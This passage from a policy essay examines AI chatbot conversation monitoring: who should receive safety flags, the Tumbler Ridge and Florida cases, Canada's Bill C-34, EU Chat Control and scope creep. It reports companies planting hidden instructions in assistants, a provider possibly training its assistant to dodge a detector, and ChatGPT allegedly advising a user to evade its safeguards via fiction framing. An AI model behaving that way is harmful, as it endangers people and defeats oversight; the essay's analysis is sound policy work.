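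Text can also get into a conversation without anybody touching the device. Over 60 days, Microsoft (2026) found 31 companies trying to slip hidden instructions into other people's AI assistants, usually to make them recommend the companies' products. *Une simple extension peut détourner votre IA et voler vos données* (Loupia, 2026) describes a researcher's finding that an ordinary extension could hijack the AI assistants in five browser products, including Chrome and Edge. There is no sign that the companies tried to incriminate anyone, but both findings make it unsafe to assume that the owner of an account wrote everything in it.

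Providers that monitor on their servers face this problem too. A local monitor makes it worse if it reports automatically or withholds the context that could clear someone.

### When the owner wants the monitor to work

Most of these weaknesses matter much less if the monitor serves the person using the device. Levy and Robinson expected offenders to use modified apps that don't report honestly, but thought that a child at risk of grooming was very unlikely to do so. The same is true of someone who wants to know whether a chatbot is feeding a delusion, or whether an AI agent has done something on their computer that they didn't ask for.

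The owner of this kind of detector gains nothing by evading it, so the developer can publish the detector and doesn't need to lock the device. If somebody plants a threat in the conversation, the owner sees a puzzling warning on their own screen.

A provider that disliked seeing its assistant flagged could study the published detector and train the assistant to avoid triggering it, without making the assistant any safer. Researchers could look for this by running other detectors on the same replies.

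Some users don't fully want to be monitored. A person who has been suicidal might set up warnings while well and switch them off in a crisis. A teenager whose parents install a monitor, or an employee whose company laptop has one, may never have wanted it and can usually find another device.

Even willing users can end up with a monitor that serves someone else's interests, as Urban VPN's customers did. A monitor that was technically unable to send anything off the device would have been of little use to a data broker.

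## Who receives the flags?

A monitor that can't send anything off the device can send flags only to the device's owner. This keeps the owner's conversations private, but nobody else can step in if the owner is in danger or might endanger others. A parent, a friend, an employer, the provider or the police could each do something that the owner can't or won't, but each could also do harm with what they learn, even when the flag is correct.

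### The user

Users rarely learn anything new about their own intentions from a warning shown only to them, but they can learn how the assistant has behaved, for example that it has been encouraging their suspicions about a neighbour for two weeks. They can end the chat, call a helpline or save the conversation as evidence for a complaint. If the monitor flags a crime novel as a murder plot, the user knows immediately that the flag is wrong, while anyone else would have to investigate.

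A warning meant only for the user can still do harm if someone else sees the screen. A woman might ask an assistant how to leave her violent husband, and he might pick up the phone when a message about domestic abuse appears. The monitor could reduce this risk by showing warnings only inside the open chat and keeping no list of past ones.

### A parent

In August 2021, Apple planned to alert parents if a young child ignored its nudity warnings. More than 90 civil-society groups objected in an open letter organised by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US digital-rights group. They pointed out that the adult in charge of a family account may be abusive, and that LGBTQ+ children with unsympathetic parents were at particular risk. Apple removed the alerts before releasing the feature that December. The child still saw the warning and could choose to message a trusted adult.

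According to OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025), parents can't read a teenager's chats by default, but OpenAI may notify them in rare cases when its system and trained reviewers detect possible signs of serious self-harm. It shares only what parents or emergency responders need to protect the teenager.

A human reviewer can see that a teenager is writing an essay on *Romeo and Juliet*, so fewer parents get a frightening message for no reason. But this means a stranger reads the teenager's chat. A local monitor that alerted parents directly would avoid that, but parents would receive all of its false alarms, and many parents would then demand to see the phone.

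A parent is one of the most useful people to alert when a child is suicidal, because they can lock up the medicines, sit with the child and call a doctor. But suppose a 15-year-old tells ChatGPT that she wants to die because her stepfather hits her. An alert about self-harm would go to the home where the danger is, and might prompt the stepfather to find out what else she has said. A reviewer who had read the chat could notice this, unlike a small classifier that only outputs the label "self-harm".

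### A contact the user chose

ChatGPT's Trusted Contact feature lets adults choose their own recipient. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* explains that the user names one adult, who has a week to accept an invitation describing the role. If that person declines, the user can ask someone else. When OpenAI's automated systems detect talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT first tells the user that it may notify the contact, and encourages the user to reach out to that person directly. Previously, only minors had a similar feature, according to heise's *ChatGPT introduces optional trusted contact for mental health crises*.

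Letting the user choose the contact in advance avoids the main problem with parental alerts, because the user decides who is safe to tell. The warning also gives the user a chance to call the contact themselves. The contact can visit or phone, and probably knows whether the user tends to exaggerate.

However, people often don't update their settings when their relationships change. Martin, the separated father, might have named his wife two years ago and forgotten about it. If he now talked about suicide, the alert could go to her even though he is angry with her, and she would learn something very private about him during a custody dispute. She might also have good reason to want to know. An app could reduce this problem by asking users to confirm their choice every few months.

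Trusted Contact does not help people who have nobody to name, and some of them are probably at high risk. It also covers only self-harm. Someone planning an attack would be unlikely to name a person to be alerted.

### An employer

Under Anthropic's scheme for business customers, the flags go to the customer's own staff. The employer learns from a flag that an employee, or an AI agent working for the employee, has done something that a classifier has labeled dangerous. If the employer also holds the logs, it can read exactly what happened. It can act quickly, for example by stopping an agent that has started deleting files.

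An employer that receives the flags can discipline or sack people. Employees ask work assistants about symptoms, pregnancies and pay disputes. Some may ask how to report their company to a regulator, and the flag would then go to the company itself. An employer could limit the damage by sending its security team only the flags about attacks on its systems and keeping the rest from managers, but employees would have to trust it to do so.

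### The provider

The provider is the only recipient that can change the assistant. If a flag shows that a chatbot helped someone plan violence, the provider can retrain it, which benefits everyone else who uses it. The provider can also ban the user's account, but that doesn't alert anyone who could check on the person, and the person can open another account or go to a competitor.

A mistaken ban harms the user much less than a mistaken arrest would, but the user may still lose years of conversations and a tool they need for work. Even if the provider takes no action, it has a record that a named person was suspected.

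### A clearing house

Banned users can move to other models, or use several at once to avoid detection, so de Mello Barreto sees a need for central reporting that would warn other developers. The precedent is the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. US law requires companies to report any child abuse material they detect to the centre, but doesn't require them to look for it.

A clearing house for violent threats could notice that the same person had been banned from three assistants within a month. It could also find the right police force, and it could hire specialists to read the conversations, which a small AI company may not be able to afford. But it would have to keep a central list of people who had said alarming things to a chatbot, so one mistaken flag could affect the novelist on every assistant she tried.

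Threats are also harder to refer to a clearing house than illegal images. Staff can confirm an illegal image by looking at it, but they would need most of a conversation to judge whether a threat was serious. De Mello Barreto adds that if companies are required to report only what they find, some may choose not to look for it.

### The police

The police can search a home, seize weapons and detain someone, so they are the recipient most able to stop an attack. They can also do the most harm to an innocent person.

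In the United States, the company largely decides whether to involve the police. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act generally restricts companies from disclosing what their users write, but it makes an exception for emergencies. As de Mello Barreto explains, a company may tell the police if it reasonably believes that someone is in immediate danger of death or serious physical injury. The police don't need a warrant because the company is volunteering the information. The exception permits disclosure but doesn't clearly require it, so one company could report a threat that another would keep to itself, and both could be within this law.

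*You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* points out that this rule dates from the era of email and messaging. Companies now apply it to conversations that are unusually intimate and hard to interpret. Its examples of the stakes include an armed police call-out in Strasbourg and two mass shootings.

When OpenAI's policy on referrals attracted attention in 2025, Futurism reported two objections that apply to any system that sends flags to the police. Someone could impersonate another person and type violent threats into ChatGPT to make armed officers raid the victim's home. Armed officers, who may have little training in calming people down, can also make a mental health crisis more dangerous.

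According to TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed ‘Dangerous’*, OpenAI said at the time that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police because of "the uniquely private nature of ChatGPT interactions". However, its rules for teenagers allow it to contact emergency responders.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system detected the ChatGPT account of a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in British Columbia. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described the company's response in a letter to Canada's AI minister. The account went to human review to determine whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether the company should tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not refer it to the police because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning", its threshold for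 a referral.

*Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* (Owen and Hayes, 2026), a memo to Canadian ministers, says that OpenAI's systems flagged the conversations several times that month and that employees debated whether to go to the police.

On 10 February 2026, the teenager, by then 18, killed her mother and stepbrother at home. She then went to the local secondary school, where she killed five children and a teacher before taking her own life, according to the German broadcaster DW. About 25 other people were injured, according to police figures in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

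After her name became public, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second ChatGPT account. Its system for catching banned users who return had missed her. O'Leary promised to improve that system, set up a direct contact with the Canadian police and periodically review the automated detectors' thresholds.

O'Leary also wrote that OpenAI would refer the original account if it found it today, under its current, more flexible criteria. The company had brought in outside experts to help refine those criteria "several months ago". Her letter is dated 26 February, so OpenAI was apparently already rethinking its threshold before the shooting. She did not say whether anyone had reviewed the accounts banned under the old threshold. Such a review would have been an obvious step, and it might have led OpenAI to alert the police in time.

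In September, the magazine *Mother Jones* published details of the alleged conversations. According to *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (The Canadian Press, 2026), ChatGPT vividly described how effective a shotgun would be in a classroom, and advised the shooter to get around its safeguards by presenting her questions as fiction. If this is accurate, a monitor that checked the assistant's replies would also have had something to flag. OpenAI could have acted on that flag without deciding whether the user was serious, since ChatGPT shouldn't give those answers to anyone.

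Nobody can know whether a referral would have prevented the attack. The police would have had eight months to act, but they would have had to decide what to do about a teenager who might not yet have committed a crime.

### The arrest in Florida

In October 2026, police in Florida arrested a woman who had allegedly told Claude that she planned to "shoot up" a nearby sheriff's office. Wilkins (2026) reported in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* that she faces a charge of making a written threat of violence, a second-degree felony.

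Wilkins's sources were the county sheriff and a local television station, WINK News. According to the station, Anthropic's software flagged the woman's chats, an employee read them, and the company judged the threat credible and informed the local police. The sheriff said that she admitted using Claude like a "diary". Wilkins quoted no statement from Anthropic, so his report doesn't show that the company confirmed any of these steps, and the woman's plan is also an allegation.

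Florida's law on written threats covers messages sent in a way that lets another person view them. A diary in a drawer would not normally meet that condition, but a chat with an AI may, precisely because the provider's staff can read it. If so, monitoring that detects a privately written threat could also help make it a crime.

On these accounts, the two companies followed very similar procedures: software flagged the chats, a person reviewed them and the company judged how serious the threat was. Anthropic then made a referral and OpenAI did not. OpenAI's mistake became obvious when people died, but if Anthropic's referral was a mistake, it may never come to light, because nobody can tell whether the woman would have hurt anyone had the police not intervened. Public pressure therefore mostly pushes providers to report more.

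### What Canada may require

The main legislative response so far is Canada's Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, which the federal government introduced on 10 June 2026. It would cover AI chatbots as well as social media. It would not require providers to report threats to the police, but it would put pressure on them in several ways. The version published by the Parliament of Canada contains these terms:

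- **Police guidelines (section 17).** A new Digital Safety Commission must issue guidelines on when a company should notify the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), and what it should include. They would apply when there are "reasonable grounds to suspect" a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person.
- **Disclosure of referrals (section 58).** Each chatbot company must tell the Commission what criteria it uses for notifying the police, "if any", how many notifications it made and to which forces. It must also publish a version that leaves out the circumstances of each case and anything that could prejudice an investigation.
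- **Crisis interruption (section 51).** If a user expresses suicidal thoughts, or an intention to self-harm or to do something that could kill or seriously injure someone, the chatbot must immediately break off. It must direct the user to a crisis service that is available at that moment and has a human being to talk to.
- **No general duty to search (section 12).** Nothing in the law requires a company to search proactively for harmful content, although regulations could require it to block uploads of child abuse material.

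The threshold in section 17 is much lower than the one OpenAI used in June 2025. A company can have reasonable grounds to suspect a risk long before it finds credible and imminent planning. The guidelines would probably have covered the Tumbler Ridge account, but they would also cover many people who are only venting. The reporting rules in section 58 would be an improvement because they would show how often each company goes to the police, though not how often it was right to do so.

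Section 51 is the most relevant to local monitoring because the user receives the flag. A classifier on the phone or in a sealed server could interrupt the chat and display a helpline without anyone at the company finding out. The bill exempts private messaging on social media from its duties but has no similar exemption for chatbots, so an encrypted assistant such as Meta's Incognito Chat would presumably have to do this too. Proving that it works would be harder, since the company must also assess how effective its measures are.

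Critics expect Bill C-34 to increase surveillance. In *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, an opinion piece for the Epoch Times, Luke Neilson of the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms argues that a company can't interrupt the right chats without examining all of them. He also expects the threat of fines to push companies to report doubtful cases to the police. *Bill C-34* (2026), a summary by the Canadian law firm Torys, puts the maximum fine at the greater of $20 million and 5% of a company's global revenue.

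Neilson is right that section 51 requires software to check every message. Section 12 doesn't prevent this, because it concerns a defined list of harmful content that doesn't include a user's own statement that they want to die. But section 51 requires only this check, which is a much smaller intrusion than a report to the police. His prediction about over-reporting is plausible but untested. Whether it comes true depends largely on how the Commission writes its guidelines, and the bill requires it to take privacy and freedom of expression into account.

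Geist told the parliamentary committee studying the bill that it leaves 50 key decisions for later, 19 to the cabinet and 31 to a Commission that does not exist yet (*Fixing the Safe Social Media Act*, 2026). The bill does not yet set the number of users that would bring a chatbot under the law. On 5 December 2026, the committee had one day of public testimony left and was due to consider amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). The bill would then have to pass its remaining stages in the House of Commons and go through the Senate.

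British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, welcomed the bill in June but said it fell short of what the province had asked for (The Canadian Press, *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says*, 2026). On 21 September, the province sued OpenAI over the shooting (Omid, *BC government suing OpenAI over Tumbler Ridge mass school shooting*, 2026). Later that week, Sharma asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code so that AI companies would face "a clear line to accountability".

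The federal government has not agreed to this. The justice minister's office replied that the criminal law already applies equally to technology companies, and pointed to Bill C-34, which does not amend the Criminal Code. Robert Diab, a law professor at Thompson Rivers University, told The Canadian Press that existing offences and the bill together would give police and prosecutors adequate tools. Holding a company responsible for what its chatbot says also would not require it to report users' conversations to anyone new, because it could comply by improving the chatbot.

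### Do people say less when someone may be listening?

If people expect a monitor to report them, some will keep quiet, including people who need help. Several studies have measured this effect, though all predate ChatGPT.

The most useful evidence is a randomised trial by Ford, Millstein and colleagues (1997), published in the medical journal *JAMA*. They played 562 Californian high-school students a recording of a visit to a doctor. The doctor promised complete confidentiality in one version, promised it with exceptions in another, and didn't mention it in a third. Among students who heard either promise, 46.5% said they would be willing to discuss sensitive subjects such as drugs and mental health, compared with 39% of those who heard no promise.

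The effect on seeking help was larger. Of the students who heard no promise, 53% were willing to see that doctor again. This rose to 62% with the limited promise and 72% with the complete one. An assistant that keeps chats private except in an emergency is making the limited promise. On these figures, the exception would remove about half of the benefit of confidentiality, but a clearly explained limited promise would still be better than no promise.

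Sending flags to parents seems especially likely to discourage young people from seeking help. Reddy, Fleming and Swain (2002) surveyed 950 girls under 18 at family planning clinics in Wisconsin. If the clinic had to tell their parents that they were seeking contraception, 59% said they would stop using some or all of its sexual health services, or delay testing or treatment for infections. Nearly all of them said they would continue having sex. The rule was hypothetical, so the real effect might be smaller. Parents may also react differently to news that a child is suicidal.

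There is also some evidence about what people do. Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, examined traffic to 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects before and after the June 2013 revelations about mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency. Views had been rising, but they dropped suddenly after the revelations and then kept declining. Reading an encyclopedia is legal, and most of those readers had presumably done nothing wrong.

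*It's Only a Computer* (Lucas, Gratch and colleagues, 2014) came closest to studying a chatbot. Participants answered personal questions from an animated interviewer on a screen. The researchers told some participants that it was automated and others that a person was controlling it. Those who believed it was automated were less afraid of revealing things about themselves, and observers rated them as more willing to open up. This suggests that human review could discourage people more than automated checks do, even if the reviewer sees only a tiny share of chats.

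Keeping quiet is harmful only if the conversation would have helped. A suicidal person who avoids a chatbot that handles the subject well loses valuable help, but someone who avoids a chatbot that would have reinforced their delusion is better off. None of these studies can show which is more common.

### Can a private warning stop anyone?

The obvious objection to a monitor that alerts only the user is that it can't stop someone who intends to hurt people. The Tumbler Ridge case supports this. OpenAI banned the attacker's account, but she still had another. A warning on her screen would have done even less. If the alleged chats are accurate, forcing ChatGPT to refuse might have denied her some advice and encouragement, but she could have carried out the attack without them.

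A policy of telling only the user will sometimes let a preventable attack happen, and its supporters should admit that. They can reply that reporting also has victims, who are harder to see. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If fear of being reported made 1% of them keep quiet, that would be over 10,000 people in a week, while OpenAI made a little over 200 referrals in a quarter. Even a slight chilling effect could therefore touch far more people than referrals do. This comparison doesn't settle which policy is better, because many of the 10,000 might be no worse off and a referral that prevents a massacre is worth a great deal.

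Reporting also becomes less effective as people learn about it. The woman in Florida allegedly wrote to Claude as if nobody else would read it, and each widely reported arrest makes other people less likely to do the same.

The best compromise is probably to match the recipient to the danger. Flags about the assistant's behaviour can go to the user, who can choose to pass them on to the provider. Flags about self-harm can go to the user and then to a contact the user has chosen. Only threats to other people need a route to the police, and a person should read the conversation first. OpenAI already does something fairly close to this for adults, although its staff and software see the conversations in every case.

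The distinction would encourage users to speak only if they understood it, and some cases don't fit it. The Tumbler Ridge attacker killed eight other people and herself, and a monitor that detected only her wish to die would have sent her a helpline number.

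## What keeps the scanning from spreading to other content?

A rule that only threats to other people go to the police is a policy, and whoever controls the monitor can change it. A later version could send the flags to someone else or look for other content, so that a monitor installed to detect planned violence starts detecting planned protests. Critics of client-side scanning call such changes scope creep.

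### The argument

The argument has four steps:

1. To find one kind of content, a detector has to examine everything within its reach.
2. What it looks for depends on a list, a trained model or a written instruction, and the company can replace any of these with an ordinary update.
3. The announced limit therefore lasts only as long as the company and the law keep it.
4. A government can change the law or put pressure on the company.

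Abelson and colleagues write that only policy decisions stop a scan for abuse images from spreading to other material that interests governments, and that a software update would be enough to extend it to voice, text or video. They say existing laws let the EU, Australia and the UK make companies retarget their scanning systems. In countries with weaker legal limits, they expect the targets to include LGBTQ+ content, activists and the rivals of authoritarian rulers.

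The pressure can also come from people with good intentions. Abelson and colleagues imagine courts ordering companies to block intimate pictures shared without consent, and copyright owners then suing to have their own material blocked. They also say they would not be surprised by pressure to add face recognition, since the US clearinghouse for abuse images also deals with missing children. Each request sounds reasonable, and granting one makes the next easier to grant.

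An update can clearly change what a detector scans for. We can only predict whether a government will demand such an update and whether the company will give in, and the answers will differ between countries.

A government could order a phone maker to add a scanner today, since phone makers can already install anything they like through an update. The company could object that it would have to design the scanner, test it and put it on a billion phones, which takes time and attracts attention. Once it has deployed a scanner, it can no longer make that objection. Apple promised in 2021 to refuse government demands to scan for other content, but it could not have used this objection after deploying its scanner.

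### Why a classifier is easier to redirect than a list

Each entry on a list of known images matches one picture. A government that used such a list to find its critics would have to guess which pictures they had on their phones. It might catch people who shared a particular cartoon, but not someone who criticised the government in her own words.

A classifier covers a whole subject, including sentences that nobody has written yet, and its boundaries are vague. "Extremism" could include instructions for a bomb or a leaflet for a banned party. A company could widen the category without renaming it, by retraining the model on new examples or by lowering the score needed to flag a conversation.

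Some classifiers already have categories that a government might want to monitor. Qwen3Guard, for example, has a label for politically sensitive topics. A company that used it only to detect violence could start reporting political conversations by no longer ignoring that label. GLiGuard receives its list of labels with each text, so a company might be able to add a target just by adding a label, though the model would probably be less accurate on a label it was not trained on.

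A model that takes its rules as written text, such as AdaGuard, is the easiest to redirect. For example, if the rule is to flag any conversation in which the user plans violence, someone could extend it to protests by adding four words, "or an unauthorised demonstration".

This flexibility is a design choice. A company could instead train a small model on one subject, such as suicide risk, that produces a single score and accepts no instructions. To retarget it, someone would have to collect new examples and train a replacement. Abelson and colleagues recommend limiting surveillance systems to one purpose in this way. Their examples are speed cameras that detect only speeding at one location and copier software that stops people from copying banknotes. A single-purpose model would slow down a company or government that wanted to extend the scanning, but the company could still send out the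 replacement in an update.

### How the EU's scanning law grew and shrank

The EU's proposed regulation against child sexual abuse, which its opponents call Chat Control, is a good test of the political part of the argument. It concerns messages between people, not chats with an assistant, but legislators have spent more than four years arguing over what companies may scan, and for what. A temporary law has meanwhile let companies scan voluntarily. Three of the limits moved separately:

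| Text | Must companies scan? | Encrypted messages | Grooming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission's proposal, May 2022 | Yes, if ordered | Included | Included |
| Parliament's position, 2023 | Only suspects, on a court's order | Excluded | Excluded |
| Council draft, October 2025 | Yes, if ordered | Included | Excluded |
| Council's position, November 2025 | No, but they may | Excluded | Included |
| Temporary law, July 2026 | No, but they may | Excluded | Included |

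#### From compulsory to voluntary

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, wanted authorities to be able to make companies search all their users' messages. For encrypted messages, this meant client-side scanning (Rudl, 2026, *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*). The European Parliament rejected that and proposed that only a court could order a search, and only of particular users or a specific group, according to a summary by the Council of the EU (2026).

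The Council represents the member states' governments, which chair it in six-month turns. Its position changed several times during 2025. Early in the year, a compromise text from the Council of the EU (2025) deleted the compulsory orders but kept a clause inviting the Commission to carry out a review within three years of the law taking effect. Denmark became chair in July and immediately restored the orders, according to Agence Europe's *Child sexual abuse material*. Later that month, a new draft limited them to images and web addresses; earlier drafts had also covered text and audio, according to Help Net Security's *Nearly 500 researchers urge EU to rethink controversial CSAM scanning proposal*. The October draft from the Council of the EU (2025) covered known and new abuse material but not grooming.

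On 26 November 2025, the governments agreed on a position without compulsory scanning. The Global Encryption Coalition's *GEC Steering Committee Statement on Council of the EU Position* welcomes the change and says that previous versions would have forced encrypted services to introduce client-side scanning. Italy still feared that even voluntary scanning could expand to other crimes, according to a leaked memo cited by Patrick Breyer, a former member of the Parliament who campaigns against the law.

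The Council dropped compulsory scanning but put grooming back in scope. According to a paper that the Council circulated in May 2026, its position allows companies to search voluntarily for known material, new material and the solicitation of children. Companies need classifiers to find grooming, so the change left more room for the type of detector that is easiest to redirect to other content. However, the temporary law already allowed companies to look for grooming.

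#### The temporary law that came back

That temporary law was due to expire on 3 April 2026. In March, Parliament voted by a one-vote margin to stop companies from automatically assessing unknown photos and texts, then rejected what was left of the extension, so the law lapsed. Meister (2026), in *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase*, reported that some large technology companies kept scanning anyway.

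The Council revived the law in July through a fast-track procedure. On 9 July, members of Parliament voted 314 to 276 to reject it, according to counts from Breyer that appear in Tsai's *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate* (2025), a blog post with later updates. The rejection failed because rejecting or amending the law at that stage required an absolute majority of all members, which was 360 according to the European Parliament's *Combating child sexual abuse* (2026). An amendment to restrict scanning to suspects identified by the judiciary failed for the same reason, with 322 votes for and 255 against.

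The European Parliament managed to exclude end-to-end encrypted messages from the law, including those on services that add the encryption later. The governments adopted the law on 23 July, according to Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026). It runs until 3 April 2028.

#### The talks in late 2026

Negotiators from the three institutions have been trying to agree on the permanent law. By June, they had provisionally agreed to leave out encrypted content, which Meister thought would rule out client-side scanning. They could not agree on the rest. Rudl (2026) reported in *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins* that a sixth round of talks on 29 September ended without a deal on private chats. Alexandersson (2026) wrote in *Chat Control 2* that the Council's negotiators had no mandate to accept orders for private messages that targeted only suspects,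 and insisted that the new rules not hinder or delay voluntary scanning.

*Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026) summarises a German diplomatic cable from 18 November that set out the governments' positions. At least nine governments wanted to let companies search for known images, new images and grooming. Some others wanted to leave out grooming, and some wanted to allow searches for known images only. Parliament wanted to limit searches to specific users and known material, with advance approval. France presented the exclusion of encrypted messages as a concession by the governments.

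A document that leaked on 1 December showed that Ireland, which now chairs the Council, had proposed removing the explicit exclusion for encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warned that this could permit client-side scanning, according to Reuter's *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (2026). Nearly 600 scientists signed an open letter against the Council's plans, as reported in Patrick Breyer's *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (2026).

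The governments' ambassadors met on 2 December to discuss a new negotiating mandate, but Reuter's report that afternoon did not include the outcome. The next round of talks is due on 8 December, and Reuter considered a deal that day far from certain. Without a deal, the temporary law stays in force.

#### What each side can take from it

Critics of scanning can point out that none of the limits lasted long. The compulsory orders that the Council deleted early in 2025 were back by July. The temporary law lapsed and returned within four months, even though more members voted against it than for it. The agreement to exclude encrypted messages was in doubt less than six months after Meister reported it.

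Supporters can reply that the opposition worked. More than four years after the Commission's proposal, no EU law requires anyone to scan encrypted messages. The EU had also talked about terrorism and organised crime, according to Abelson and colleagues, but each of these texts dealt only with child sexual abuse.

The scope-creep argument is mainly about what happens after a detector is on people's phones, and this law never put one there. The closest evidence is the scanning that companies already did on their own servers, which continued after its legal basis lapsed. An established system therefore seems hard to switch off.

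Part of the reason is that switching it off draws criticism. More than 245 organisations condemned the lapse in April as an "alarming and irresponsible gap in child protection", according to the *Joint Statement on the End of EU Legal Basis to Detect CSA* from ECLAG, a coalition of children's-rights groups. They had a point, since the scanning does find abuse. Switching off a monitor for AI conversations would draw criticism too. Once it had helped to stop one attack, any politician who proposed removing it would be held responsible for the next.

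### Asking a person's own AI agent

Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, worries about a form of scope creep that wouldn't require an update. He expects people to give AI agents access to nearly everything on their phones, so the agents can answer email, order food and deal with the bank. If the police asked, such an agent could also tell them whether its owner has illegal pictures, has written anything hateful in her private notes or is cheating on her taxes.

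Officials could even describe this as protecting privacy, because no officer would read her files and the police would learn something only if the agent reported that she had probably broken the law. Green thinks the important question is who may talk to the agent, and that it makes little difference whether it runs on the phone or in sealed hardware on a server.

His argument is hard to answer by refusing to install scanners, because people will install the agent themselves, for good reasons. On a phone that already has an agent, a local monitor would add little to what the software can detect, but it might add a way to send the results to someone else.

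The police would still need a way to question the agent. The provider would have to build it, and could refuse or challenge the order in court. The answers would also be unreliable. If the tax authority questioned the agents of ten million honest taxpayers and 1% of the agents wrongly accused their users, it would get 100,000 false accusations. Officials might still be tempted to ask, since it would take so little effort.

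### The dispute over scam calls

Experts had already argued about whether a detector that reports to nobody is dangerous. In May 2024, Google announced that it was testing a feature in which a small model on the phone monitors calls and alerts the owner if the conversation resembles a scam. Google said the conversation would stay on the device.

Several privacy experts raised concerns in a TechCrunch article. Lukasz Olejnik welcomed the protection against scams but warned that someone could later repurpose the same capability for social surveillance. Michael Veale warned that regulators and legislators could abuse it; the EU was then considering compulsory client-side scanning. Green feared that service providers might one day refuse to carry data without cryptographic proof that a scanner had checked it.

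Nadim Kobeissi, another cryptographer, responded in *Critique of the TechCrunch Article on Google's Call-Scanning AI* (2024). He found Olejnik's and Veale's concerns "somewhat reasonable" but wrote that they had no concrete evidence that Google or anyone else planned such a use. He had himself campaigned against Apple's photo scanner, which he argued was dangerous because Apple had designed it from the start to report its users, not because it ran on the phone. Devices have scanned their owners' content for decades, for example to filter spam or sort photos by face.

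In its *EU academic letter response*, a rebuttal of an open letter from scientists, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection points out that Apple already uses client-side scanning to detect sensitive photos. The centre rejects the claim that such scanning gives outsiders access to a device.

Kobeissi is right about the present, since a scam warning that never leaves the phone gives Google and the police no information and benefits the owner. His demand for evidence of plans is less convincing, because Veale's warning was mainly about legislators, and Google can't promise what a future parliament will do. Spam filters are a better argument for his side, since they have scanned people's email for years without being used to inform on them. But the opposite has happened with China's Green Dam filter and Urban VPN's browser extension.

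A detector with no way to report would need both a new target and a way to send results to someone else before it could be used against the device's owner. A phone maker could add both in one update, but that update would be much harder to pass off as routine maintenance than one that only added targets.

### Brakes on the list of targets

Engineers and legislators have proposed several ways to stop a monitor's scope from growing. Each would make some kinds of expansion harder.

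#### Agreement between countries

Apple planned to use only fingerprints that organisations under two different governments had submitted. This would have stopped one government from secretly adding a picture, but not two governments working together. Abelson and colleagues recall that for decades the American and German intelligence services secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold encryption equipment to other countries. Services that could keep that secret could presumably also get the same picture onto two lists, and a secret list would give them a strong incentive to try.

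A classifier has no entries to compare in this way. The nearest equivalent would be for bodies in two countries to each train a classifier, and to report only conversations that both models flagged. If one government had its model trained to detect protests, the other model would not flag the same conversations. But the phone would have to run two models, and the pair would miss more real threats than either one alone.

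#### Public proof of what the detector looks for

Apple's published checksum would have shown that every phone had the same list, but not what was on it. In principle, a company could use cryptography to prove that particular organisations had approved every entry, or that a certain picture was not on the list. A political party could, for instance, check its own posters. But checks like this would cover only the pictures that somebody thought to check, and the public could not legally look at the list's other pictures.

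Text classifiers are easier for outsiders to inspect, because a company can publish the whole model. But testing cannot show that the model will never flag an innocent phrase, and the results apply only to the version tested. Abelson and colleagues think a detector facing determined opponents may need daily updates, which would leave testers permanently behind.

#### Update logs

A phone could refuse to run any detector that did not appear in a public log. That would make it difficult to give one person a special version without anyone noticing. Anyone who hijacked the updates would also leave a trace in the log. French and Dutch police took over the update server of Encrochat, a chat app popular with drug dealers, and sent users an altered version that made their messages easy to intercept. Most people are probably glad the police did this, but the same method would work on a newspaper's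 phones.

A log of fingerprints, like Meta's, doesn't show how a model has changed, and it is useful only if somebody watches it. A monitor that takes its rules as written text is the easiest kind to redirect, but its redirection is also the easiest to expose, because the log can include the full wording of the rules. Anyone could then see "or an unauthorised demonstration" appear on the day it was added.

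Logs are much less useful against a government that acts openly. They would have made little difference in the EU, where governments tried to widen the scanning through legislation.

#### Expiry dates

An expiry date forces legislators to decide again. The EU's temporary law shows that this can work, because it did lapse, and Parliament obtained the exclusion for encrypted messages when the law returned. But voting rules can weaken an expiry date. In July, the law's opponents needed 360 votes to stop it, so absences and abstentions counted in its favour. An expiry date is a much stronger safeguard if renewal requires a majority to vote for it. Even then, only the permission to scan expires, and the software stays in place.

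Legislators also need evidence for their decisions. From 1 February 2027, companies that scan under the temporary law must publish their hits, error rates and false positives, according to Alexandersson. The Commission's evaluation is due in February 2028, only about two months before the law expires. Figures for each type of content would show whether the scanning had spread, but a company that was secretly looking for something else would presumably leave that out of its figures.

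#### Limiting who, not what

Parliament's position in the EU talks would limit scanning in a different way, by letting companies search only particular suspects. Expanding the list of content to search for would then do much less harm, because most people would never be searched. Abelson and colleagues describe a similar limit in mobile networks, whose wiretapping systems can handle only so many taps at once. Police are supposed to have a court order for each tap, and auditors can check how the police use the system.

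This would prevent mass surveillance better than any rule about content. But it would defeat the purpose of a monitor on everyone's phone, which is to find people nobody suspects yet.

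## What does the law allow?

US law gives a company much more freedom to check its users' conversations voluntarily than it gives the government to order those checks. The Fourth Amendment forbids "unreasonable searches and seizures", so the police usually need a warrant, but it binds only the government. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act does restrict companies from looking at what their users write. Companies usually avoid this restriction by putting consent in their privacy policies, though de Mello Barreto notes that the legal value of such consent is often questioned.

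### When a company searches on the government's behalf

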